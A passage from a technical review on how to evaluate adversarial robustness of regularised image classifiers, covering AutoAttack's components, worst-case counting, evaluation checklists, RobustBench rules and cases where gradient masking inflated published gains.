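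Their proposed mechanism concerns how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, which is closer to what AWP controls than to what CURE or TASER penalises. They measured this curvature on normally trained networks, so the link to adversarial training is indirect. Their accuracy figures still justify naming the activation in every report and using the same one in both models.

### Settings to report

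The table lists the settings a reader needs to rebuild a regularised model, with examples from the work above. It covers training only.

| Setting | What to state | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | The full formula, the value used, every value tried and the rule for choosing | Zhang and colleagues: weights 0.1 to 5 in the sweep, 1 and 6 in the main results |
| Norm and scale | The norm inside the penalty, sum or average over outputs, the range of pixel values | Kozyra and Reinert: squared Frobenius norm, averaged over outputs, pixels from −1 to 1 |
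| Finite-difference step or random samples | $h$ and any division by $h^2$, or the number of random draws and their radius | Kozyra and Reinert: 4 probes; Fidel and colleagues: 5 perturbed copies |
| Inner attack | The quantity it climbs, starting point, radius, number of steps, step size | Zhang and colleagues: divergence, noise of 0.001, radius 0.031, 10 steps of 0.007 |
| Point of evaluation | Original, augmented or perturbed image | Fakorede and colleagues: perturbed images that the model still classifies correctly |
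| Output acted on | Loss, logits, probabilities or margin | Kozyra and Reinert: smooth logit margin in the adversarial runs |
| Auxiliary model | Its source, training data and noise level | Kozyra and Reinert: public diffusion model at timestep 50 |
| Activation function | Name and constants, for both models | Yu and colleagues: Swish with its largest second derivative set to 7 |
| Schedule | Training from scratch or fine-tuning, the epoch at which the method starts, the checkpoint reported | Kozyra and Reinert: 200 epochs from scratch, AWP from epoch 10 |
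| Added training time | The ratio to the baseline on the same hardware, with preparation listed separately | Kozyra and Reinert: 1.17 to 1.27 times with adversarial training |

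## Which attacks must be run, and how must they be described?

Researchers evaluating a regulariser should run the whole AutoAttack ensemble on both the regularised model and its baseline, then try at least one attack designed for the penalty. They should describe the attacks as fully as the training, because the same regularised model can be more accurate than its baseline under one attack and less accurate under another.

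### What each type of attack can show

A single-step attack, such as the fast gradient sign method, computes one gradient per image. Carlini and colleagues note that its inventors proposed it to show that neural networks are nearly linear, not as a strong test. Many defences resist it almost perfectly, so a high score against it is poor evidence of robustness. The attack is still useful for catching mistakes, because an iterated attack that succeeds less often than a single-step one is probably faulty.

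Iterated gradient attacks such as PGD are the main attacks in a white-box evaluation. They fail when the gradients are misleading, and they tend to overstate the robustness of a model trained on the same attack. TRADES and MART both train on images from a short PGD run, so the same attack should not be the only test of these models. Adding a close variant doesn't help much. For example, the basic iterative method, which some papers list as a separate attack, is PGD without the random starting point.

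A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest such change found for image $x$, robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x)>\varepsilon$. A single run therefore gives the whole curve of accuracy against radius, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The attack may miss a smaller change, so the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every radius.

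Score-based black-box attacks use only the model's output scores and work by trial and error. Hard-label attacks use only the predicted label and are much slower. Both kinds should succeed less often than gradient attacks, which use more information. If random search succeeds on images where a gradient attack failed, the model is probably masking its gradients. Black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries per image, and they often fail against randomised models.

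In a transfer attack, the evaluator creates adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target, so the attack doesn't need the target's gradients. For a regularised model, the baseline is an obvious substitute because it has the same architecture and training data. RobustBench lists a network with an added differential-equation block that scores 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made on the network it was built from lower that to 64.20%. The original network scores 66.56%, so adding the block actually reduced robustness.

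A targeted attack pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. Trying each wrong class in turn often works better than an untargeted attack, which accepts any error, even though hitting a chosen class is harder in theory. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared an untargeted attack restarted five times with a targeted version run against nine classes. The targeted version gave the lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For the local linearity (LLR) network, robust accuracy was 52.85% under the targeted attack and 55.46% under the untargeted one.

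### AutoAttack step by step

AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein built so that evaluators would not have to tune attacks for every new defence.

The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss, run once for 100 iterations. Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout. APGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the whole permitted range, and shortens it when progress stalls. Each iteration takes a normal PGD step to a provisional point $z^{k+1}$ and then adds some momentum:

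$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^k+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k)+0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\big).$$

With a budget of 100 iterations, the program checks its progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the iterations since the previous check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the highest loss found has changed since then. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far, so it gradually shifts from exploring widely to refining.

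The second component is APGD on a different loss, because cross-entropy has a weakness that no step size can fix. Its gradient is

$$-(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. If the model is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0 and the gradient all but vanishes. Anyone can produce this condition by multiplying all the logits by a large number, which changes no predicted label. Take a four-class model with logits 8, 5, 2 and 0, the first for the correct class. Here $1-p_y$ is about 0.05. After multiplication by 100 it is about $10^{-130}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow.

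The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{k\neq y}z_k-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example it is (5 − 8)/(8 − 2) = −0.5, and with the logits multiplied by 100 it is −300/600, again −0.5. A common multiplier cancels in the ratio, and a constant added to every logit cancels in each difference. The loss is positive only when the model has the label wrong.

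This property is especially useful for testing regularisers because several penalties act on the logits and can shrink or stretch them. If the attack uses cross-entropy loss, a difference in logit scale between the regularised model and the baseline could make the attack weaker on one of them.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, with target class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

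The denominator has to change because, if the target were the third-ranked class, the original denominator would be the negative of the numerator and the loss would stay at −1. The program runs 100 iterations against each of nine target classes, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10.

The choice of loss seems to matter more than the step rule. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD variant with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with the untargeted DLR loss.

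The third component is the targeted version of the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-distance attack. At each iteration, it approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target class by a flat surface and moves the image towards that surface, keeping the change to the image as small as possible. It also runs for 100 iterations against each of nine target classes. The attack counts as successful only if the change is within the radius.

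Square Attack, the fourth component, is a score-based black-box attack. It tries random changes to the image, keeps those that help the attacker and stops after 5,000 queries. An image that survives all four components has been through those queries and 1,900 gradient iterations.

Croce and Hein report robust accuracy under each component separately. The table shows their CIFAR-10 figures for plain adversarial training, three regularised models from earlier sections, and a network with an unusual activation function, k-winners-take-all.

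| Model | APGD, cross-entropy (%) | APGD, targeted DLR (%) | Targeted FAB (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| LLR | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
| CURE | 41.72 | 38.50 | 38.97 | 47.69 | 38.50 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

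On the first four models, targeted DLR alone comes within 0.24 points of the full ensemble, so it is a reasonable quick check during development. It cannot replace the ensemble in a final report, because black-box search beat every gradient attack, including targeted DLR, on the model in the last row. FAB found no adversarial examples for that model.

### Counting the worst case image by image

AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any component fools the model on it. Let $c_a(i)$ be 1 if the model still labels image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images and $m$ attacks,

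$$\frac1n\sum_i\min_a c_a(i)\ \le\ \min_a\frac1n\sum_i c_a(i)\ \le\ \frac1m\sum_a\frac1n\sum_i c_a(i).$$

The left-hand side is the per-image worst case, the middle is the accuracy under the single most successful attack, and the right-hand side is the average over attacks.

An invented test set of ten images shows how the choice between them can change a gain. A tick means the label is still correct after the attack. Both models get image 10 wrong even without an attack.

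| Model and attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |
| Baseline, attack B | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Baseline, worst case | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |
| Regularised, attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
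| Regularised, attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Regularised, worst case | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 40% |

Averaging over the two attacks gives the baseline 55% robust accuracy and the regularised model 65%, a gain of 10 points. Taking the more successful attack for each model also gives a gain of 10 points, from 50% to 60%. But if an image counts as robust only when it withstands both attacks, the regularised model is 10 points worse, because the attacks fool mostly the same images on the baseline but entirely different ones on the regularised model.

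Averaging can also reverse a ranking in published data. TRADES is 0.24 points ahead of LLR under AutoAttack in the earlier table, but averaging the four components puts LLR ahead, 55.46% to 55.32%. (The comparison is slightly generous to TRADES, which faced a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255.)

Per-image counting is only as reliable as the set of attacks it includes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports a per-image worst case over the clean prediction, a single-step attack, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, and a 30-step attack on the margin between logits. This method of counting is correct, but all four attacks use gradients and so tend to miss the same images. The paper sensibly also reports AutoAttack results.

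### The 2019 checklist

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues predates AutoAttack but is still the standard list of ways an evaluation can go wrong. They warn against following it mechanically, because some useless defences would pass every item and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" calls for the strongest possible attacks, adapted to the defence. It says that existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because researchers tuned those settings on older defences. AutoAttack relies on such defaults. Croce and Hein reply in effect that even papers that tried to follow the checklist had published poor evaluations, so the field needed a test that works without expert tuning. They propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test for any new defence. The two positions are compatible, and together they support running AutoAttack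 first and then a tailored attack.

Under the checklist, evaluators should run at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the model's predicted label. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, but it has no label-only attack. It has no transfer attack either, so the evaluator must add one.

To test convergence, the evaluator doubles the number of iterations and checks that the attack does not succeed more often. A 20-step attack can stop too early, as it did on the small network from the activation amplification paper, which lost further accuracy when PGD ran for 100 steps. The evaluator also enlarges the radius. The success rate should keep rising, and the attack is faulty if the rate never reaches 100%, since a large enough change can turn any image into one of another class.

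Hyperparameters such as the step size can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to report each one and explain how they chose it. They also recommend starting the search from random points, and mention earlier work that found ten starts effective.

Finally, a paper should release its code and the trained models it evaluated, ideally with a one-line command that classifies an image. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined a group of defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

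### RobustBench's rules and its two robustness columns

RobustBench can apply one attack to every entry because it restricts which classifiers may enter. According to Croce and colleagues, a classifier must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, give the same output for the same image, and contain no optimisation loop in its forward pass. Classifiers that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. Most regularisers change only the training, so the classifiers trained with them meet all three rules.

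A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained weights, which the maintainers use to run the evaluation themselves. They may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

The leaderboard has one column for robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest value from any accepted evaluation. A report should quote both. The two values differ for 16 of 99 entries in the copy of 2 April 2026. In eleven of those, an extra targeted attack by the original authors lowered the figure by at most 0.13 points. In the other five, the reductions range from 0.37 to 11.10 points. When the two values are identical, it may only be because nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

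AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack, run after the gradient attacks, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set). Croce and colleagues added the warning after studying the k-winners-take-all network, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence about whether an evaluation is reliable. RobustBench flags neither of its two MeanSparse entries, even though their apparent gains disappeared under adapted attacks.

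### What to disclose

The name "AutoAttack" does not fully specify an evaluation. For randomised classifiers, Croce and Hein use untargeted losses, average 20 gradients at each step, leave out FAB and limit Square Attack to 1,000 iterations. Even for ordinary classifiers, their introduction mentions five restarts for each gradient attack, whereas the main text describes one run of the first attack and nine targets for the other two. A report should therefore state:

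- the norm and the exact radius, with the range of pixel values it refers to;
- every attack and its loss, whether it was targeted and at how many classes;
- the number of steps or queries, the step size or the rule that sets it, the starting point and the number of restarts;
- the number of test images and how the evaluator selected them;
- the software package with its version or commit, and every setting that differs from the default;
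- how the results of several attacks were combined.

The exact radius can matter when comparing gains of typical size. RobustBench marks seven entries, including TRADES, as using 0.031 instead of 8/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists a small CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy is 44.43% at 8/255 and 30.32% at 12/255. If accuracy falls at a constant rate as the radius grows, using 0.031 instead of 8/255 would raise this network's robust accuracy by roughly a third of a percentage point. If the attacker must save the image with whole-number pixel values, 0.031 lets each value change by at most 7 steps, while 8/255 allows 8.

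### Reduced runs

Full AutoAttack takes a lot of compute on large networks, so some papers run only part of it. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, openly reports such a run. The paper replaces the last layer of existing robust networks with one that compares an image's features to a prototype of each class. The evaluation problem is the same as for a regulariser, though this method is not one. With a single graphics card, Wang used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, cut the attack from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB. The remaining attacks were APGD with cross-entropy, "APGD-DLR" (which could mean either the targeted or the untargeted version) and Square Attack.

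Wang estimates that the resulting scores are about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. For the four CIFAR-10 baselines, the difference ranges from roughly zero to 0.6 points. Some of this may be chance, because 2,500 images give a noisier estimate than 10,000. The claimed gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points are larger than this difference.

The discrepancy could affect the comparison, although Wang argues that using the same settings for every model rules this out. The same settings can produce different errors on different models. The half-point estimate comes from ordinary adversarially trained networks, whereas the new layer, by Wang's account, obscures gradients, so the error from stopping at 40 steps may be larger with that layer. Leaving out FAB is also riskier with this layer. FAB adds almost nothing to targeted DLR on TRADES or LLR, but in Croce and Hein's results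 it was the most successful component on four CIFAR-10 networks on which APGD with cross-entropy had failed badly.

To compensate, Wang made adversarial examples on two substitutes, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, and tested them on the finished model. This is a sensible adaptation that goes beyond standard AutoAttack, but it does not show how including the omitted steps and images would have changed the results.

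Tables should label a run like this as reduced, not simply as "AutoAttack". An accurate label would be "reduced AutoAttack: APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and Square Attack, 40 steps, 2,500 test images, no FAB", with any extra attacks named beside it. The baseline needs the same reduced run, and its leaderboard score is not a substitute. If resources permit only one full run per model, the full runs should be on the final matched pair. If a paper shortens only the test set, stating the number of images is enough. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images.

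### AutoAttack and its alternatives in late 2026

AutoAttack is still the default. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench. Croce and colleagues have said they would adopt another attack if it needed no tuning and consistently did better with similar compute on a wide range of models.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes a program that builds an ensemble of attacks. The program repeatedly adds whichever attack and number of steps causes the most new misclassifications per step. Because each addition tends to catch fewer new images than the last, this greedy choice provably achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible success rate for the number of steps used. The guarantee holds only for the model and images on which the program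 built the ensemble. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for each of two norms and applied both unchanged to 45 leading defences. The results were as good as or better than those of existing ensembles in all but one case, and in 29 cases they set a new lowest robust accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues apply the same greedy idea to minimum-distance attacks and let the user set the query budget, which AutoAttack does not. They count queries as the total number of forward and backward passes through the model. They scored each ensemble by how close its curve of accuracy against radius came to the lowest curve that their whole pool of attacks could produce. With 4,000 queries, their ℓ2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences not used to build it. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries in their tests.

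Under the ℓ∞ norm, which most CIFAR-10 work on regularisers uses, their ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of the 13. The score also covers a range of radii, so it does not show which ensemble is stronger at 8/255. For now, the new ensembles are most useful alongside AutoAttack, particularly when a report includes a curve over several radii. Without AutoAttack, the result would be hard to compare with nearly everything published since 2020.

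## Why have regularised models so often looked more robust than they are?

Published robustness gains have often shrunk or disappeared under a stronger attack, because the original attack worked less well on the new model than on its baseline. The measured gain includes any difference in how much the attack overestimates each model's robustness, and using the same attack settings on both models does not remove that difference.

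Nobody knows either error exactly, but a second, stronger evaluation exposes part of it. Let $D$ be the number of points by which a model's accuracy falls when the stronger evaluation replaces the weaker one. Then

$$\text{gain}_{\text{weak}}-\text{gain}_{\text{strong}}=D_{\text{regularised}}-D_{\text{baseline}}.$$

If both models lose 3 points under a stronger attack, the gain stays the same, although both original figures were too high. If the regularised model loses 24 points and the baseline loses 3, at least 21 points of the original gain came from the weaker attack rather than the training.

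### What AutoAttack did to published figures

In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, most of them from recent conference papers. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. Some of the published figures come from only part of the test set, so small differences may be due to chance.

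The table compares six of the CIFAR-10 models with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, using the published figures that Croce and Hein list. The models differ in more than their training method, so the gains do not come from the regularisers alone.

| Model | Published (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gain over Mądry and colleagues, published | Gain, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
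| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.04 | – | – |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 53.08 | +9.39 | +9.04 |
| LLR | 52.81 | 52.84 | +5.77 | +8.80 |
| CURE | 41.4 | 38.50 | −5.64 | −5.54 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 36.64 | +13.56 | −7.40 |
| Hidden-space restriction | 32.32 | 0.28 | −14.72 | −43.76 |
| Jacobian adversarially regularised network | 15.5 | 0.26 | −31.54 | −43.78 |

The TRADES gain hardly changed, because TRADES and the baseline each lost about 3 points. LLR, the local linearity regulariser, is the one model whose published figure barely changed under AutoAttack. Its inventors had attacked it with a variant of PGD that used 180 restarts and 200 iterations, far more than AutoAttack uses. This thorough testing put LLR at a disadvantage in published comparisons, where it appeared to be 3.62 points behind TRADES. Under AutoAttack, the difference is only 0.24 points.

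Feature scattering is a variant of adversarial training, not a penalty, but it shows how badly a comparison can go wrong. It was 13.56 points ahead of the baseline in its published results, but is 7.40 points behind when evaluated with AutoAttack.

The Jacobian adversarially regularised network kept 71.43% accuracy under Square Attack, the black-box component of AutoAttack, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 53.10%. An evaluator who ran only Square Attack on both models would have reported a gain of 18.33 points. But APGD with cross-entropy, one of the gradient attacks, reduced the regularised network's accuracy to 2.06%. Croce and Hein had to retrain this network from its inventors' code, so part of the fall from 15.5% to 0.26% could reflect a difference in training. That difference can't explain the gap between Square Attack and APGD, because both attacked the same copy.

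RobustBench also lists a ResNet-18 trained with manifold regularisation. The model labels 90.84% of unmodified images correctly, but only 1.35% under AutoAttack, almost as few as a network with no defence.

### How a regulariser can mask gradients

Some attacks fail because large gaps between a model's logits make the cross-entropy gradient round to exactly zero, as described earlier. PGD then leaves the image where it is, and the evaluator counts the model as robust on that image. A small but nonzero gradient doesn't cause this problem under the ℓ∞ norm, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry and so takes the same step whether the entry is 1 or one millionth.

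A CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, a 2019 paper by Atzmon and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was still 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, which would make the network one of the most robust ever trained, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. To find the cause, Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran PGD on 1,000 test images each time. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely reduced accuracy. Dividing the logits made the attack far more effective.

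Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, has the same effect because it saturates the last layer. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) measured a distilled network's accuracy at 99% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under APGD with the DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. A regulariser could have this effect without directly targeting the logits' scale, for instance by rewarding a wide margin between the correct label and the rest.

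A non-zero gradient can also point an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose a two-class model misclassifies an image once the loss exceeds 0.69, and an attacker can move the image up to eight steps left or right along a line. The loss starts at 0.30 and initially falls by 0.01 per step to the right, so PGD moves left. After eight steps left, the loss is only 0.38, and the attack fails. To the right, the loss falls to 0.27 after three steps but then climbs to 1.5 at the eighth, so PGD has missed an adversarial example. The squared gradient at the original image is only 0.0001, so this image would add very little to a gradient penalty.

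A restart near the right-hand end would find the error in this example. But a real image has 3,072 values, so a handful of random starts covers very little of the space around it.

Training can produce such shapes because it lowers the penalty in whatever way is easiest. A smoothness penalty evaluated at the training images does not measure how the model behaves a few steps away from them. An adversarial regulariser's penalty is low when no harmful change exists, but also when the short attack used in training misses one. Neither penalty distinguishes robustness from masking, so the evaluator has to test for masking separately.

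Adversarial logit pairing is a well-known case. A network can bring the clean and perturbed logits together by making the training attack ineffective. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in a 2018 workshop paper that logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks. Croce and Hein cite that paper as evidence that PGD can greatly overestimate robustness and that its success depends heavily on the step size. Testing a logit penalty at a single step size therefore gives weak evidence of robustness, however many steps the attack takes.

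### How MeanSparse gained under AutoAttack and lost under an adapted attack

Even AutoAttack can work better on one model than on another. The clearest examples come from MeanSparse, the operator from the first section that turned small gains into losses. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*MeanSparse*, 2024) derived it from a regulariser that penalises the number of features in a layer that differ from their mean. In the final method, they freeze the weights of an adversarially trained network and insert the operator before its activation functions, without further training.

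For each channel of a layer, they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the features over the training set. The operator then acts on each feature $a$:

$$a\mapsto\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. On the first CIFAR-10 network in the table below, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.60%.

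The operator also blocks gradients. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and a threshold $\alpha\sigma$ of 0.2. The operator sets a feature of 0.15 to 0, and would do the same if the feature changed slightly, so the gradient through it is zero. Raising the feature by 0.1 takes it past the threshold to 0.25, and the output jumps from 0 to 0.25, but an attacker can't tell from the gradient at 0.15 that this jump is possible.

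*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the standard remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the image through the real network, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the troublesome layer with a similar function that has useful derivatives. The simplest replacement is the identity, which passes the gradient through unchanged. In the example, the attack would then receive a slope of 1 instead of 0 and could push the feature out of the band.

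The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that replacing the layer in both the forward and backward passes, which means optimising against a different network from the target, was much less effective or failed completely.

RobustBench lists results for three MeanSparse models under both versions of APGD with this approximation. Two of the models are for CIFAR-10 and one is for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

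| Dataset and base network | Base, AutoAttack (%) | MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | Gain | Base, best known (%) | MeanSparse, best known (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | +1.57 | 73.71 | 73.10 | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | +1.01 | 71.07 | 68.94 | −2.13 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | +2.11 | 42.66 | 42.25 | −0.41 |

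The adapted attack lowered the accuracy of the MeanSparse models by another 2.18, 3.14 and 2.53 points, more than the whole gain in every case. These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness. They are weaker evidence that it does harm, because the two CIFAR-10 base networks have no listed result from an attack stronger than AutoAttack, and such an attack might lower their accuracy too.

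Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operator masks gradients and that this could explain the improvement under white-box attacks. They argue that the improvement is still real, citing two tests on a small ResNet-18. In the first, they ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients. In the second, they adapted PGD to the operator and still found higher accuracy than for the base network. The table lists these results with their other measurements for $\alpha=0.2$.

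| Attack | Base (%) | MeanSparse (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 57.37 | 60.30 | 2.93 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56 | 53.89 | 2.33 |
| Adapted PGD, 50 steps | 51.56 | 53.56 | 2.00 |
| APGD, both losses | 49.12 | 50.37 | 1.25 |

The gain shrinks as the attack gets stronger. It is more than twice as large under Square Attack, the weakest of the four on this network, as under APGD, so the Square Attack result is a poor guide to the gain that remains under a strong attack. The adapted attack leaves 53.56% of the images correctly classified, while unadapted APGD leaves only 50.37%, so the adapted attack is too weak to establish whether the defence works.

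The adapted attack is weak partly because of its design. It maximises the cross-entropy minus a penalty on any change to the features that the operator blocks on the original image. The penalty is meant to steer the attack away from changes that the operator would remove. But it also discourages pushing a blocked feature out of the band, which is the change that shows up in the straight-through gradient but not in the ordinary one.

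Amini and colleagues look for the threshold $\alpha$ that gives the highest robust accuracy without hurting clean accuracy. If $\alpha$ changes both the model's robustness and the attack's effectiveness, choosing it by accuracy under that attack selects for masking as well as robustness. On the RaWideResNet, accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy rose from 73.87% to 74.74% at $\alpha=0.25$ and fell to 72.37% at 0.5. Tuning a regularisation coefficient λ against a weak attack carries the same risk, and a stronger attack in the final comparison may favour a different λ.

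### How to detect a failing attack

Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic checks for gradient attacks. Each one looks for a particular failure and comes with a remedy.

| Failure | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is exactly zero or cannot be computed | Use a straight-through or similar approximation |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random perturbations |
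| Discarded success | The final image is classified correctly, but an earlier one fooled the model | Keep the best image found |
| Stopped too early | The last ten iterations still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| Wrong model attacked | The image fools the substitute that supplied the gradients, but not the defended model | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
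| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Change the loss |

They tested the checks on defences whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong, using 100 test images for each. One was an ensemble trained to promote diversity among its member networks. Its inventors had evaluated it with only ten steps of PGD. When they repeated that test, the ensemble kept 48% accuracy, but with 100 steps its accuracy fell to zero.

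The k-winners-take-all network needed three of the remedies. Its output jumps as the image changes, so the gradient at a single point is almost meaningless. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points around the image, kept the best image found and ran more iterations, which reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two of the checks still showed problems for some images, so the true accuracy may be lower than 9%.

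Some attack software discards successful attacks. PGD can find an adversarial example and then step past it to an image that the model classifies correctly. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) return the last image even when an earlier one fooled the model. If this happens more often on the regularised model, for example because its loss is bumpier, the measured robustness gain will be too large.

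AutoAttack can also inflate measured robustness in transfer attacks, because it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example on the substitute model. Testing the regularised model on that image measures clean accuracy. Saving the perturbed image with the highest loss instead avoids the problem.

Errors in the evaluation code can be just as damaging. Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, was reported to be three times as robust as the best existing methods. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced signs of gradient masking in its evaluation to a bug. Correcting one line of code reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's inventors then added a new component, but this version contained a second bug. After Carlini changed one more line, robust accuracy fell below the baseline. Carlini could correct both bugs because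 the evaluation code had been released, which is one of the items on the 2019 checklist.

A triggered check is a reason to investigate a result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong. Pintor and colleagues ran the test with no size limit on six published robust models, with ten images for each, and every model triggered it. They conclude that the evaluations of all six are unreliable. One of these models, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), resisted the unlimited attack on three or four of the ten images, depending on the loss. Yet RobustBench still lists 59.53% as both the model's AutoAttack accuracy and its best-known accuracy, the figure Croce and Hein obtained in 2020. An unlimited attack can evidently fail on a model whose reported robust accuracy at 8/255 is roughly right.

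AutoAttack also prints warnings when it detects randomness or zero gradients. RobustBench's reliability flag depends on Square Attack, which is a black-box attack. Pintor and colleagues object that the flag cannot catch every flawed evaluation, because black-box search is harder and slower than following a gradient.

MeanSparse shows the limits of these simpler checks. On the ResNet-18 with $\alpha=0.2$, accuracy was almost ten points higher under Square Attack, a black-box search, than under the gradient attack APGD, as expected if the gradient attack works. Accuracy under APGD also fell steadily as the radius grew, from 50.37% at 8/255 to 13.41% at 16/255, which is also expected. But comparing total accuracies under the two attacks reveals masking only if it weakens the gradient attack by more than its usual ten-point lead. Masking added 2 to 3 points to the measured accuracy of the three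 leaderboard models, which is too little for this comparison to detect but enough to produce a typical published gain.

Changing the attack's loss can also fail. On a classifier with a built-in detector for unusual inputs, APGD reduced accuracy to 20% with the DLR loss and to 2% with cross-entropy. Pintor and colleagues found that the classifier's scores were nearly all equal on such inputs, which made the denominator of the DLR loss tiny and weakened the attack. Neither loss is reliable on its own, so an evaluation should include both.

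### Adaptive attacks on a smoothness-regularised model

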